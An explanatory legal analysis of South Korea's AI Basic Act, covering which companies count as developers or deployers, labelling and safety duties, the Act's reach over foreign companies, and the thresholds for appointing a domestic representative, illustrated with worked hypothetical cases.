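# Enforcement, Fines and Foreign-Company Obligations under South Korea's AI Basic Act

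## What the Act is and what it requires of AI companies

The AI Basic Act (the Act) is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. Its full English title is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, so many English-language writers call it the AI Framework Act. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the ministry) administers it.

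Most of the Act deals with promoting the AI industry; lawmakers put the share at 80 to 90 per cent, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026). The remaining articles place duties on companies that offer AI or services built on it. The ministry can investigate breaches, order companies to correct them and impose administrative fines of up to 30 million won (about US$20,000). The duties also apply to companies abroad whose AI affects Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a representative in Korea. The ministry is holding off on most investigations and fines for at least the first year.

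### How the Act came about

A general AI law became part of official policy with the government's National AI Strategy of December 2019. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives a detailed history of what followed. Sangchul Park teaches law at Seoul National University and belongs to the presidential AI council that has called for amendments, so he writes as both an insider and a critic.

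Lawmakers introduced eleven bills in the 2020–2024 term. A subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023, but civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected to a clause stating the principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later, and the bill lapsed when the term ended. Nineteen new bills followed, which the Assembly's science committee merged on 26 November 2024. During this second attempt, lawmakers dropped the contested clause and replaced "high-risk AI", the term in the EU's AI Act, with "high-impact AI". When the merged bill reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee in December, its chairman urged members to pass it and fix anything unfinished through later amendments. In April 2025, a lawmaker introduced a bill to delay enforcement for three years, but it got too little support.

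The Act resembles the EU's AI law in outline, but its duties and penalties are lighter and it has no list of forbidden uses. Unlike the EU law, it also doesn't set separate duties for each kind of company in the supply chain, and this omission causes most of the later disputes about which company is responsible for what.

The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a Seoul law firm's briefing, dates the vote to 30 December 2025, while DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* dates it to 31 December. Both give 20 January 2026 as the promulgation date. Provisions that needed no further rules, such as the reorganisation of the presidential AI council, applied from 22 January 2026. The rest took effect on 21 July and mainly concern AI promotion and public procurement. Public bodies must give AI products priority consideration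 when they buy goods or services. The state may pay for AI services for people who have difficulty using them, a public venture fund may back AI start-ups, and universities and companies may set up AI research institutes with the ministry's permission.

The official article lists for the original Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025) and the amended Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) show that the three added articles are all in the chapter on industry. The articles on company duties, investigations and fines keep their numbers and subjects. A company that does not sell to the Korean state can largely set aside the July changes.

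### Which rules bind

The Act gives little detail, so companies have to read it together with three lower layers of rules. The Enforcement Decree (the decree) sets the thresholds and methods that the Act leaves to presidential decree, and it binds companies as the Act does. The president signed it on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*.

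Ministry notices rank below the decree, and the minister issues them where the Act calls for them. Article 32 leaves the detailed safety methods for very large AI systems to such a notice. Article 34 does the same for high-impact AI, but the minister may only recommend that companies follow the details. The ministry published a draft of the high-impact notice in March 2026 and of the safety notice in July. Neither notice was in force by 29 October, according to the Busan Ilbo newspaper report *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026).

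The lowest layer consists of five ministry guidelines from January 2026, covering transparency, safety, the test for high-impact AI, the duties of high-impact operators, and impact assessment. A company will find most of its practical answers there, but the guidelines do not bind the courts, as Park points out. The ministry has used them to narrow the Act, and a court could read the Act more broadly. Only the guidelines are interpretive, although Andrew Eichen, in an analysis for the privacy association IAPP, describes the decree that way too.

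### Who counts as an AI business operator

The Act's duties fall on "AI business operators", which Article 2 divides into AI developers and AI deployers, though one company can be both. A developer develops AI and provides it to others. A deployer uses a developer's AI to provide an AI product or service. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a briefing on the transparency guideline, names OpenAI and the Korean internet company Naver as developers. Its example of a deployer is Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on top of AI models.

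A user is anyone who receives an AI product or service, and users have no obligations under the Act. A YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's video generator Sora is a user. So is a producer who uses AI-generated effects in a film, even though the producer is a business that sells the film.

The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" differently, to mean a business that uses AI in its own work. In Park's example, company A develops hiring software, B resells it, C recruits with it, and D applies for a job at C. Under EU law, C is a deployer with duties towards D. Under the Korean ministry's guidelines, A is both developer and deployer, B is a deployer, and C is a user whom A and B must protect. D is an "affected person", for whom the Korean Act makes almost no provision.

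The ministry chose this reading to spare ordinary businesses. Park finds it strained, because a definition based on "using" a developer's AI fits the recruiting company better than a reseller, and the EU model that lawmakers were following covers companies like the recruiter. The argument is serious, and no court has settled it yet. The presidential AI council has asked the ministry to prepare amendments that would protect affected persons instead of users and separate the duties of developers, distributors and deployers.

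Suppose a company in Seoul licenses a language model from an American developer and offers the public a chatbot that runs on it. The American company is a developer and the Seoul company is a deployer. If the Seoul company modifies the model enough that the system performs significantly differently, it becomes a developer too, because the ministry, as Eichen explains, counts such modification as developing. If the American company also offers Koreans its own chatbot, it is a deployer for that service.

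### AI that a company uses only in-house

Both halves of the definition depend on "providing" something, so it is unclear what duties a company has for AI that it builds and uses only internally. The decree waives notice and labelling for AI that an operator uses solely for its internal business, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). The guidelines also exclude companies that use AI internally to develop their own products. Neither rule resolves whether the other duties apply, and neither covers affiliated companies that share one system, since each affiliate is a separate legal person.

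The Federation of Korean Industries, a lobby for large companies, put this problem first among 19 proposals that it announced on 29 October 2026. As 박 reports, the federation wants the law to separate in-house AI from commercial services unless the AI is high-impact, and to treat sharing between affiliates as internal use where the group meets security and management conditions. Other proposals on the list would

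- make the company that turns a general-purpose tool into a high-impact service responsible for managing the risks;
- narrow the definition of generative AI, which at present might catch systems that only produce a score or a probability;
- clarify whether AI that searches for drug candidates or predicts toxicity counts as a research tool, which the guidelines exempt from the high-impact duties;
- have the ministry finish its two outstanding notices.

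Consumer protection is another reason to want the same clarity. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Bae, Kim & Lee, raised the case of a lender at a seminar on 16 November. The lender screens loan applications with AI it built itself. It could argue that it provides loans, not AI, so it is neither a developer nor a deployer and need not tell applicants about the AI. Applicants who do not know that AI was involved can hardly contest its result. Kang said that the wording leaves room for this argument, but did not claim that the lender is exempt.

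Two points count against it. Article 2 lists loan assessment among the fields of high-impact AI, and Shin & Kim's example of a company that is both a developer and a deployer is one that develops generative AI and provides loan screening. But the ministry's treatment of the recruiting company supports the lender's position. If a business that buys a screening tool is only a user, it is hard to see why a business that builds the same tool for itself has "provided" anything. The federation's proposal would not exempt the lender, because its exemption excludes high-impact AI.

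### Notice and labelling: Article 31

Article 31 contains the duties that apply to the most companies. By late September 2026, 212 of the 461 online enquiries received by the ministry's help desk were about these duties (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

An operator that offers a product or service using generative or high-impact AI must tell users so in advance. The decree accepts notice in forms including packaging, a contract or terms of use, a manual, an on-screen message, or a sign where the operator provides the service. Park doubts that such general disclosure always counts as the prior notice to users that the Act requires.

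The operator must also label what generative AI produces. The label can be one that people can perceive, such as a logo or a spoken announcement, or one that only machines can read, such as a digital watermark or metadata (information stored inside the file). If the label is machine-readable, the operator must still tell the user at least once, in words or sound, that AI made the output. The chair of the Assembly's science committee pressed the ministry to add this requirement, and companies complain that it defeats most of the purpose of an invisible mark.

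The form of the label depends on where the output goes. If the output stays inside the service, the operator can put the label in the interface. For example, a chatbot can open with a notice or keep a logo on display, and a game can mark a character's name as AI. If users can download or share the output, the output itself must carry a label, even if the interface already has one. This label can be a header or file metadata for text, a comment for program code, and a logo or watermark for an image.

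Stricter rules apply to deepfakes, which the Act describes as artificial sound, images or video that people can hardly tell from the real thing. Under the ministry's guideline, deepfake labels must be perceptible to people, and a video must show its logo throughout the AI-generated passage. The operator must consider its main users' age and their physical and social circumstances. For artistic or creative works, it may use a less intrusive label, such as one that appears at a different time from the main content.

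The decree waives all or part of these duties where the use of AI is obvious from the product's name, the text on the screen or the output itself. The other exception is for purely internal business use.

Article 31 addresses all AI business operators, but the guideline narrows this to the operator that supplies the product or service to its final user, which in practice means the deployer. In the Seoul case, the Korean company, not the American developer, must therefore provide the notice and the labels for the chatbot. For ordinary conversation, a line in the terms of use and a greeting that identifies the chatbot as AI are enough. If customers can save a picture the chatbot has made, the company must ensure that the picture itself carries a mark, which must be visible if the picture could be mistaken for a photograph.

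An invisible mark is harder for a deployer to arrange. The company that builds the model is usually better placed to add one, so an unnamed legal expert quoted by 조 would put the duty on that company. EU law already makes the developer's side responsible for watermarks and the deployer responsible for visible labels. An amendment bill before the National Assembly, still in committee on 28 September 2026, would also divide the labelling duty between model developers and deployers by role. If it passes, foreign model developers could owe labelling duties in Korea for services that other companies run.

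The Act does not cover users, so no version of Article 31 applies to someone who crops a logo out of a picture and posts it. Shin & Kim note that the authorities have no legal basis for penalising a user who removes a watermark. A separate bill to amend the law on information networks would require people who post AI-generated material to label it.

### Safety of high-performance AI: Article 32

Article 32 concerns a handful of companies at most. It covers AI systems whose training took more computation than a threshold in the decree, and the decree adds two further conditions. A system counts as high-performance AI only if all three hold:

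1. its cumulative training computation came to at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer;
2. it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
3. its level of risk is such that it could broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights.

The threshold is a total number of operations, although Eichen and Lee both give it as operations per second. According to Park, no Korean model reached it in early 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimates that two American models exceeded it, xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26. The developers' own counts are not public. Park also argues that training computation alone is a poor measure now that models gain much of their ability from computation done while they are in use.

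An operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life cycle. It must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the minister. Eichen lists the details:

- The company updates its risk assessments every quarter and entrusts them to a team independent of development and marketing.
- It reports a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it, describes its initial response within seven days and the resolution within 15.
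- It files its safety documents within three months of determining that a system meets the criteria, and files again within one month if a modification raises the risk.

Article 32 leaves the methods and filing rules to a notice that the ministry had not yet adopted in October 2026. Until the ministry adopts it, a company that missed one of these deadlines could reasonably question whether it had broken a binding rule. The basic duties to manage risk and report the results apply either way, because they are in the Act itself.

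The duty lies with the developer that trained the system, so our Seoul company has no duty under Article 32 as long as it uses the American model unmodified. It can take on the duty by substantially modifying a high-performance system. Eichen's examples include fine-tuning (further training on new data) that changes the system's scope or risks, changing the architecture, and integrating the system with a high-impact one. Eichen also lists "retaining" a third or more of the parameters (the numbers a model learns), which is evidently a typo for "retraining". Fine-tuning is routine among companies that build on other people's models, so the boundary deserves attention even though few systems are covered.

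### High-impact AI: Articles 33 to 35

High-impact AI is AI that may significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights and is used in one of the fields listed in Article 2. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), these fields include energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, transport, health care and medical devices. They also include biometric analysis in criminal investigations, school assessment, decisions by public bodies, and judgements that significantly affect a person's rights, such as hiring and lending. The decree can add fields.

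Under Article 33, an operator must review in advance whether its AI belongs in this class. The operator may ask the ministry for confirmation, but the answer is administrative guidance and does not bind a court. Under the guideline, the operator first checks whether the AI serves a listed field, and then whether its effect could be significant. In many fields, a system generally falls outside the class if a person with real authority examines its output and makes the final decision, but is more likely to fall inside if the person merely signs off on the output.

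The ministry has acknowledged that few systems currently meet this test apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 and above, which drive without a human in defined conditions. Companies are still unsure what qualifies. High-impact AI was the second most common subject at the help desk, with 117 enquiries. At the November seminar, Kang asked whether insurance pricing and automated investing count along with loan screening, and what happens when an employee only consults an AI score. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University whom 조 interviewed, wants the Act or a binding decree to define "significant" so that companies can predict the result of the test.

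An operator whose AI does qualify must take five kinds of measure under Article 34. The guideline divides the work between developers and deployers, and Eichen sets out the division in detail. In outline it is this:

| Measure | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Treats risks from design, data and training, and passes records to deployers | Treats risks that arise in use, drawing on incidents and complaints |
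| Explanation | Documents how the system works and what data trained it | Explains results to users and publishes how to request an explanation |
| User protection | Collects data lawfully, designs for safety and tests the system | Tests it in its actual setting, receives complaints and arranges redress |
| Human oversight | Builds in the means to detect errors and stop the system | Keeps staff able to pause, restart or disable it |
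| Documentation | Keeps records for five years | Keeps records for five years |

Operators must also publish the main points of their plans and the name and contact details of the people who supervise the AI, though they may withhold trade secrets. The decree exempts certain operators, such as makers of digital medical products or self-driving cars, from some or all of these measures if they comply with their own sector's laws. It also allows a deployer that has not materially changed the system to adopt the developer's measures for risk management, explanation and user protection, but the deployer remains responsible for its own human oversight and documentation.

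Article 35 imposes a weaker duty, under which operators "shall endeavor" to assess beforehand how their high-impact AI affects people's basic rights. The guidelines assign this task to deployers. A company that makes no assessment faces neither an order nor a fine, but it has a commercial incentive to make one because public bodies must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed. On Park's reading, this is also the only duty in Articles 31 to 35 that protects the people an AI system affects and not just its users.

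For an ordinary customer-service chatbot, the Seoul company has to carry out the Article 33 review and record its reasoning, but the review will normally lead to no further duties. If the company adapts the chatbot to interview job applicants and reject the weaker ones without meaningful human review, it would have to do the work in both columns of the table. This is because hiring is a listed field, and the guideline treats a company that integrates a general-purpose model into a high-impact system as a developer in its own right. The work includes documenting the training data of a model the company did not train, so it depends on the American developer for that information. The federation complains that developers currently need only make an effort to supply it.

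## When the Act applies to a company outside Korea

Under Article 4(1), the Act applies to conduct outside Korea if it affects the Korean market or users in Korea. As Shin & Kim summarise it in Korean, the paragraph sets no other conditions, such as an office, a server, a sale or a minimum number of users. Article 4(2) excludes some AI for defence and national security.

The Act applies to a company outside Korea if its activities affect either the Korean market or users in Korea. Users count based on where they are, so a French student in Seoul counts and a Korean living in Paris presumably does not.

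### The effects test

Lawyers call a rule like Article 4 an effects test. Article 4 is wider than the establishment and targeting tests that laws covering foreign companies often use.

Under Article 4, foreign companies that provide AI to users in Korea must comply with the Act even if they have no physical presence there, according to *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, a 2025 analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The Act therefore covers an American company that serves Koreans from California. An establishment test, which depends on where a company has its seat, a branch or an office, could leave that company outside the law.

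A targeting test depends on whether the company aims its service at customers in the country. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, uses one for foreign companies that offer goods or services. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough to meet the test, but prices in a local currency or text in a local language can help show that the company wants customers there. Article 4 of the AI Basic Act does not refer to the company's aims, so a foreign company may come under the Act if Koreans find its service on their own and start using it.

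The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) summarises the EU's AI Act as covering companies inside and outside the EU if people use the AI system in the EU. The think tank considers the Korean rule potentially broader, because a company might "indirectly impact" the Korean market through AI-driven analysis without placing any AI system on that market. However, the Korean Act does not use the word "indirectly". The EU's AI Act also covers foreign providers and deployers even if people in the EU use only the output of their systems, so the two rules differ less than the summary suggests.

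The Act's definitions limit the effects test. Only AI business operators have duties, so an effect in Korea does not by itself create a duty. For example, a New York hedge fund that trades Korean shares with AI it built itself may well affect the Korean market. But it does not provide AI to anyone, so it is probably neither a developer nor a deployer. If so, it has no duties under the Act.

Article 4 mentions users and the market, but not "affected persons". That is the Act's separate term for people whose life, physical safety or fundamental rights an AI product or service significantly affects (translated by Sun Gyoo Kang, 2025, in *South Korea's AI Framework Act and Its Obligations for Businesses*). Suppose an American employer buys a screening tool and uses it to reject people in Korea who apply for remote jobs. The applicants are affected persons, not users, so the Act could apply only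 through an effect on the Korean market. Even then, the employer would be only a user under the ministry's guidelines.

### The Act has no size threshold

A foreign company can come under the Act without having to appoint a representative in Korea. Under Article 4, the Act can apply to companies of any size. The duty to appoint a representative, in Article 36, falls mainly on foreign operators with high revenue or many Korean users.

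The two rules are separate, so a company below the thresholds for a representative can still be covered by the Act. In *[AI & LAW] 국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, 이 (2026), a lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo, treats the representative as a way to enforce the Act against companies that it already covers. The rules are easy to confuse because briefings for foreign companies tend to present them side by side. Lee covers them under a single heading, and the International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, discusses American companies that serve Koreans from abroad and then lists the thresholds for a representative.

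A start-up in Berlin might run an image generator, have 3,000 subscribers in Korea and earn two million euros a year worldwide. It would be far too small to need a representative, but it would still have to give its Korean users the notice and labels required by Article 31. Whether Korea could collect a fine from it is a separate question. A very large company with no effect on Korean users or the Korean market does not need a representative either, because the Act does not apply to it.

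### The exclusion for defence and national security

Article 4's second paragraph exempts AI for national defence or national security from the Act, provided that a presidential decree specifies that AI. Accounts differ on whether the paragraph includes a word such as "solely". Sun Gyoo Kang translates it as covering AI "solely" for these purposes. *A New Era for AI*, an overview from the legal publisher Chambers, and the Future of Privacy Forum both use "exclusively". But in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, Yang (2025), a researcher at the Korea Labor Institute, quotes the paragraph in Korean without any such word.

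A foreign company might sell the same image-recognition system to armies and airports. If the Act's exclusion for military AI covers only AI with no other purpose, the system stays under the Act. Without that limit, the company could argue that the military version is excluded. Most accounts include the limit, so it is safer to assume that it applies. Under either wording, AI with a military purpose is excluded only if the decree also specifies it. The exclusion applies to the AI, not its maker, so a foreign arms manufacturer has no general exemption for its civilian products.

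Before the Act passed, lawmaker Lee Geon-tae told the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December 2024 that national security was so broad a purpose that operators could use this paragraph to avoid regulation at will. Lee also asked how the Act could exempt a system on security grounds if it was dangerous enough to count as high-impact AI. Kim Kyung-man, a senior ministry official for AI policy, replied that the EU's law also leaves out national security, because security agencies discuss such matters in a forum of their own. That reply gives a reason for the exclusion but doesn't address how to keep it narrow. In an extreme example from Yang, a program that collects and analyses people's biometric data without permission might escape the Act if it served national security.

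### ChatGPT or Gemini offered to Koreans from abroad

The Act clearly covers companies that serve Korea from abroad. 이 writes that it applies to any foreign operator that offers a service with a Korean-language interface or earns revenue from Korean users, even if the operator has no server or office in Korea. On this reading, a free chatbot in Korean is covered too. The Korean firm Anguk Law Offices and a Chambers practice guide also interpret Article 4 this way.

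Because OpenAI and Google offer these chatbots directly to the public, they owe Korean users the notices and labels themselves.

### A foreign model inside a Korean company's service

Suppose the American developer in the earlier example has only one customer in Korea, the Seoul company that runs a public chatbot on the developer's language model. The developer never deals with the people who chat with the bot. The Act very probably still applies to the developer, because it supplies AI to a company in Korea. Park explains that the ministry's rules count downstream deployers such as the Seoul company as users.

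In its 2025 comments on the draft decree, the CCIA, a US trade group for technology companies, asked for the definition of "user" to be narrowed to the end user who receives the final product or service. That change might not have taken the developer outside the Act, since its model would still affect the Korean market through the chatbot. Selling through a cloud platform or reseller would not obviously help the developer either, since, according to Eichen in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a deployer may obtain its AI from the developer directly or indirectly.

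It is harder to determine how much a developer covered by the Act must do. The CCIA argued that deployers should handle notice and labelling because developers abroad often cannot see or control how other companies integrate their models and present them to the public. The ministry gave deployers those duties in its final guidelines. The American developer keeps only its duties for high-performance and high-impact AI. Park also lists the advance review for high-impact AI as a developer's task under the ministry's rules, although Article 33 covers every operator. For an ordinary customer-service chatbot, the developer could come under the Act but have little to do beyond that review.

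### Downloadable weights that a Korean company runs itself

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, for anyone to download, and a company in Busan runs the model on its own servers. If the Busan company offers the public a service built on the model, it has the same duties as the Seoul company.

Whether the Act applies to the Chinese company is unsettled. The company has developed AI and made it available, and the definition of a developer does not mention payment or a contract. Its model now affects the Korean market. But it did nothing specifically to supply Korea, and it may not know that the Busan company exists. Eichen's detailed account of the guidelines does not cover weights that a foreign company publishes for general download.

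A university laboratory that publishes weights could also argue that it is not an AI business operator, because an operator must be engaged in business related to the AI industry and a laboratory with no product or service may not be. Sun Gyoo Kang's translation of the definition also includes organisations, individuals and state institutions, so the laboratory could not rely on the fact that it isn't a company alone.

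The answer matters most for very large models. For smaller ones, the Busan company has most of the duties either way. But a publisher of high-performance AI would also have to monitor and respond to safety incidents, which it can hardly do for copies that run on other companies' servers and that it cannot recall.

### An English-only site with a few Korean visitors

A hypothetical Canadian website uses generative AI to rewrite CVs. It is free, available only in English and not advertised in Korea, but about twenty people there submit a CV each month. They are users, and on a literal reading of Article 4 the site affects them. Visitors who only look at the home page are not users, because they have not received an AI service.

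Because Article 4 sets no lower limit on "affect", it would, read literally, give duties in Korea to almost any generative AI service on the open internet, including services whose owners do not know that they have Korean users. 이 mentions a Korean interface and Korean revenue as examples of what brings a company under the Act, but does not present them as a minimum, so a free English-language site with neither could still be covered. If the Canadian site charged for subscriptions, a few payments from Korea would give it the second feature.

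None of the lawyers named above cites a ministry answer to this objection. The International Trade Administration reports that the ministry emphasises "minimum regulation", which makes action against such a site unlikely, but light enforcement does not exempt the site from the Act.

Korean competition law gives some idea of what a court might do, because its clause on conduct abroad has nearly the same wording as Article 4 of the AI Basic Act. In a 2014 case about air cargo surcharges, the Supreme Court limited that clause to conduct with a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on the Korean market. If the courts applied that standard to the Act, a free website with twenty users in Korea would probably not meet it. But the competition clause covers only effects on the market, while Article 4 also covers effects on users, so a court could decide that a direct effect on a few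 users is enough.

### AI output that reaches Korea through a customer

Foreign AI can also affect Korea even when nobody there receives an AI service. The ministry's guideline on high-impact AI gives an example from the film industry, which Shin & Kim reproduce. A company that develops software to make actors look younger is a developer. A company that uses the software to provide a de-ageing service to a film studio is a deployer, and the studio is its user. The streaming platform that shows the finished film has no role under the Act, and neither do its subscribers.

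If the studio were in France and sold the film to a Korean streaming platform, it would still be only a user, so it would have no duties under the Act however many Koreans watched the film. The guideline supports this, because the studio's role does not depend on where it is.

Whether the Act applies to the de-ageing company depends on its customer. If it works from London for a Korean studio, it has a user in Korea and the Act applies. If it works for the French studio, its only user is in France, and its work reaches Korea as part of a finished film. That might still count as an effect on the Korean market. But the London company would then have to give a French customer a notice under Korean law, and that odd result is a reason to read Article 4 more narrowly. Neither the guideline's example nor a court ruling settles the question.

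A foreign company that runs AI abroad and sells credit scores to Korean lenders has a weaker argument than the film studio that the Act does not apply to it. Its customers also receive only output, but each score is an AI assessment of a loan applicant in Korea, which looks much more like an AI service than a film does. The Future of Privacy Forum advises companies to check whether the Act applies if they make algorithmic decisions that affect Korean businesses or individuals. The scoring company would be unwise to rely on the film example, and Shin & Kim themselves warn that the answer depends on each company's role and business structure.

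## The domestic representative: who must appoint one and what it does

Article 36 requires a foreign AI business operator to appoint a domestic representative if it has no address or business office in Korea and meets one of four tests in the decree. The representative is a person or company in Korea that deals with the ministry on the operator's behalf. The operator must report the appointment to the ministry, and it risks an administrative fine if it doesn't appoint a representative.

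Without a domestic representative, the ministry would have to seek every document from a company's headquarters abroad. The Act took the idea from Korean telecommunications and privacy laws, which, as 이 notes, had already used representatives for several years.

### The four tests

Article 29 of the decree sets the tests. An operator has to appoint a representative if it meets any one of them:

1. total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
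2. revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services in the previous year;
3. a daily average of at least 1 million users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
4. an earlier administrative fine for defying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation.

The first test counts all revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. A foreign hotel chain with sales of 3 trillion won and a small booking chatbot for Korean guests would meet the test. If the Act applies to the chatbot and the chain has no premises in Korea, the chain needs a representative.

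The threshold for AI revenue is a hundred times lower than the one for total revenue. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* puts it at $6.6 million, which a successful start-up can reach quickly. Jeon writes in *A Closer Look At Korea's Foundational AI Act* (2025) that the tests for total revenue and users resemble those in Korea's privacy law, while the AI-revenue test is an addition. It is the test most likely to surprise a company that doesn't think of itself as large. The Washington think tank ITIF warned in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that "blunt regulatory triggers" in the Act could misdirect oversight. Revenue is a blunt trigger because it bears little relation to the risk that a company's AI poses to people in Korea.

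The user test is based only on October to December of the previous year. A chatbot that launches in January and has three million daily Korean users by March therefore cannot meet the test until the following January. A service that meets the test in January and then loses most of its Korean users still meets it for the rest of that year.

It is less clear whose users count. Shin & Kim describe them as Korean users of AI products or services, so a shopping site would presumably count only the people who use its AI assistant. The American developer that supplies a model to the Seoul company's chatbot is a harder case. If two million people a day talk to the chatbot, they are users of the Seoul company's service, and the developer could argue that its only user in Korea is the Seoul company. That argument is sound under the Act's definition of a user, but a developer of that size would probably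 meet one of the revenue tests anyway.

The test based on an earlier fine has no minimum size. The Canadian CV site with twenty Korean users would meet it if the ministry fined the owner for ignoring an order to add a missing label. The test as 이 words it also has no time limit, so a single fine might leave a small company with a lasting duty to keep a representative.

This test changed before the decree became final. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from November 2025, the fourth test was whether the ministry had asked the company for data after an incident involving its AI service. The ministry could have brought a small foreign company under Article 36 just by making that request. Under the final version, the company must first defy an order and be fined. This protects small companies from a sudden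 duty, but the ministry may have no contact in Korea in the weeks after an incident, when it would need one most.

### Whether revenue means worldwide or Korean revenue

The decree counts only users in Korea, but the summaries by 이, Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration contain no such limit for either revenue figure. It is therefore unclear whether revenue earned outside Korea counts.

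For total revenue, the ministry appears to mean worldwide revenue. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, which covers a September 2025 ministry briefing, describes the 1 trillion won as annual sales "based on headquarters". It applies this description only to total sales, so it does not settle how to count revenue from AI services.

Worldwide revenue is the more natural reading there too. The decree specifies domestic users but not domestic revenue, and it would be odd for two revenue tests in the same list to cover different territories without any indication. The argument for counting only Korean revenue is that the worldwide reading would require a Brazilian company that earns 11 billion won from AI, nearly all of it in Brazil, to appoint a representative in Korea because of forty Korean subscribers. A test based on Korean revenue would select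 companies with a substantial business in the country. That might be better policy, but it requires adding the word "domestic" to the decree's revenue test, and a company near the threshold would be safer counting its worldwide revenue.

Many companies sell AI as part of a larger product, which also makes the figure hard to work out. If an office software company adds an AI assistant to a subscription without raising the price, its AI revenue could be nothing, the whole subscription or some share of it. It is also unclear whose revenue counts in a corporate group. Article 36 applies to the operator, which suggests counting only the revenue of the company that provides the AI, but the phrase "based on headquarters" could mean the revenue of its parent. Neither 이 nor Shin & Kim gives a rule for either problem.

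### Two worked examples

A hypothetical Dutch company had total revenue of 900 billion won last year, including 12 billion won from AI services. It averaged 300,000 daily users in Korea from October to December, has never been fined and has no office in Korea. Its total revenue and user numbers are below the thresholds, but its AI revenue exceeds 10 billion won, so it must appoint a representative even though AI accounts for just over 1 per cent of its revenue.

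That answer assumes that worldwide AI revenue counts. If the AI revenue test covered only Korean revenue, and only 4 billion of the 12 billion won came from Korean customers, the company would meet none of the tests.

In the second example, the exchange rate determines whether a company needs a representative. An American company had revenue of $680 million, almost none of it from AI, and has few Korean users. Companies must convert foreign revenue into won at the average rate for the previous year, or for a corporation's previous financial year. At 1,450 won to the dollar, $680 million is 986 billion won and the company does not need a representative, but at 1,500 won it is 1.02 trillion won and the company does. The requirement starts to apply at about 1,471 won to the dollar, where the revenue reaches 1 trillion won.

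Jeon converted the 1 trillion won threshold to about $750 million in September 2025, the law firm Cooley to about $681 million in January 2026, and the International Trade Administration to $662 million later in 2026. Our American company would be below the threshold on the first two figures and above it on the third. None of these figures is a safe guide for a company near the threshold, which has to use the average rate for its own accounting year. Because that rate is an average, a sharp fall in the won for a few days makes little difference.

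The exchange rate affects the smaller threshold in the same way. A start-up with $6.8 million in AI revenue falls below 10 billion won at the lower rate (9.86 billion won) but exceeds it at the higher one (10.2 billion won). This threshold matters more for a company that mainly sells AI, because the company will pass 10 billion won in AI revenue long before it reaches 1 trillion won in total revenue.

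### What the representative does

The representative has three tasks, which Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) sets beside the duties they relate to:

- It submits to the ministry the results of the safety measures that Article 32 requires for high-performance AI.
- It asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact AI under Article 33.
- It supports the company in carrying out the Article 34 measures for high-impact AI, which includes checking that the documents are accurate and up to date.

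The representative of a Californian company that sells interview software to Korean employers might have two of these tasks. Hiring is a listed field for high-impact AI, so the company may want the ministry's opinion on whether its software qualifies. The representative would send the request with supporting documents, such as an overview of the service. A panel of experts advises the ministry on such questions. Under the November 2025 draft, the ministry generally had 30 days to answer and could extend this once by another 30 days if it gave the company written reasons. If the software was high-impact, the representative would help with the Article 34 measures and would check, for example, that the documents still described the current version after an update.

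A company whose image generator has two million daily users in Korea must appoint a representative because of its user numbers. But the system is not high-performance AI, so the representative has no safety results to submit. It is not high-impact AI either, so there are no safeguards to support, and the company does not have to ask the ministry to confirm this. The company's main duties are the notices and labels under Article 31, which are not among the representative's three tasks, so the representative may have nothing to do.

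This mismatch arises because Article 36 mostly uses a company's size to decide who must appoint a representative, while the representative's tasks depend on what kind of AI the company provides. The duty still has some value in the image generator's case, because it gives the ministry and the public a named contact in Korea.

Some accounts give the representative a wider role than the three tasks. Cooley describes an agent that is legally responsible for responding to government inquiries and safety reports, and CSET describes one that liaises with the government on the company's behalf. Both fairly describe what the ministry wants, but the three tasks do not include responding to a fact-finding investigation, receiving a corrective order or handling users' complaints. In practice, the ministry is likely to contact the representative first about all of these. In a dispute, however, the company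 could argue that delivering an order to its representative was not the same as delivering it to the company.

### Who can serve and what the company must publish

The representative can be an individual or a legal entity, as long as it has an address or business office in Korea. Law firms and ordinary companies qualify, including the foreign operator's own subsidiary. According to help desk guidance that 이 cites, the representative does not have to be a Korean national but must communicate easily in Korean, because it has to be able to deal with users in Korea and give the regulator accurate material. However, none of the representative's three tasks involves contact with users.

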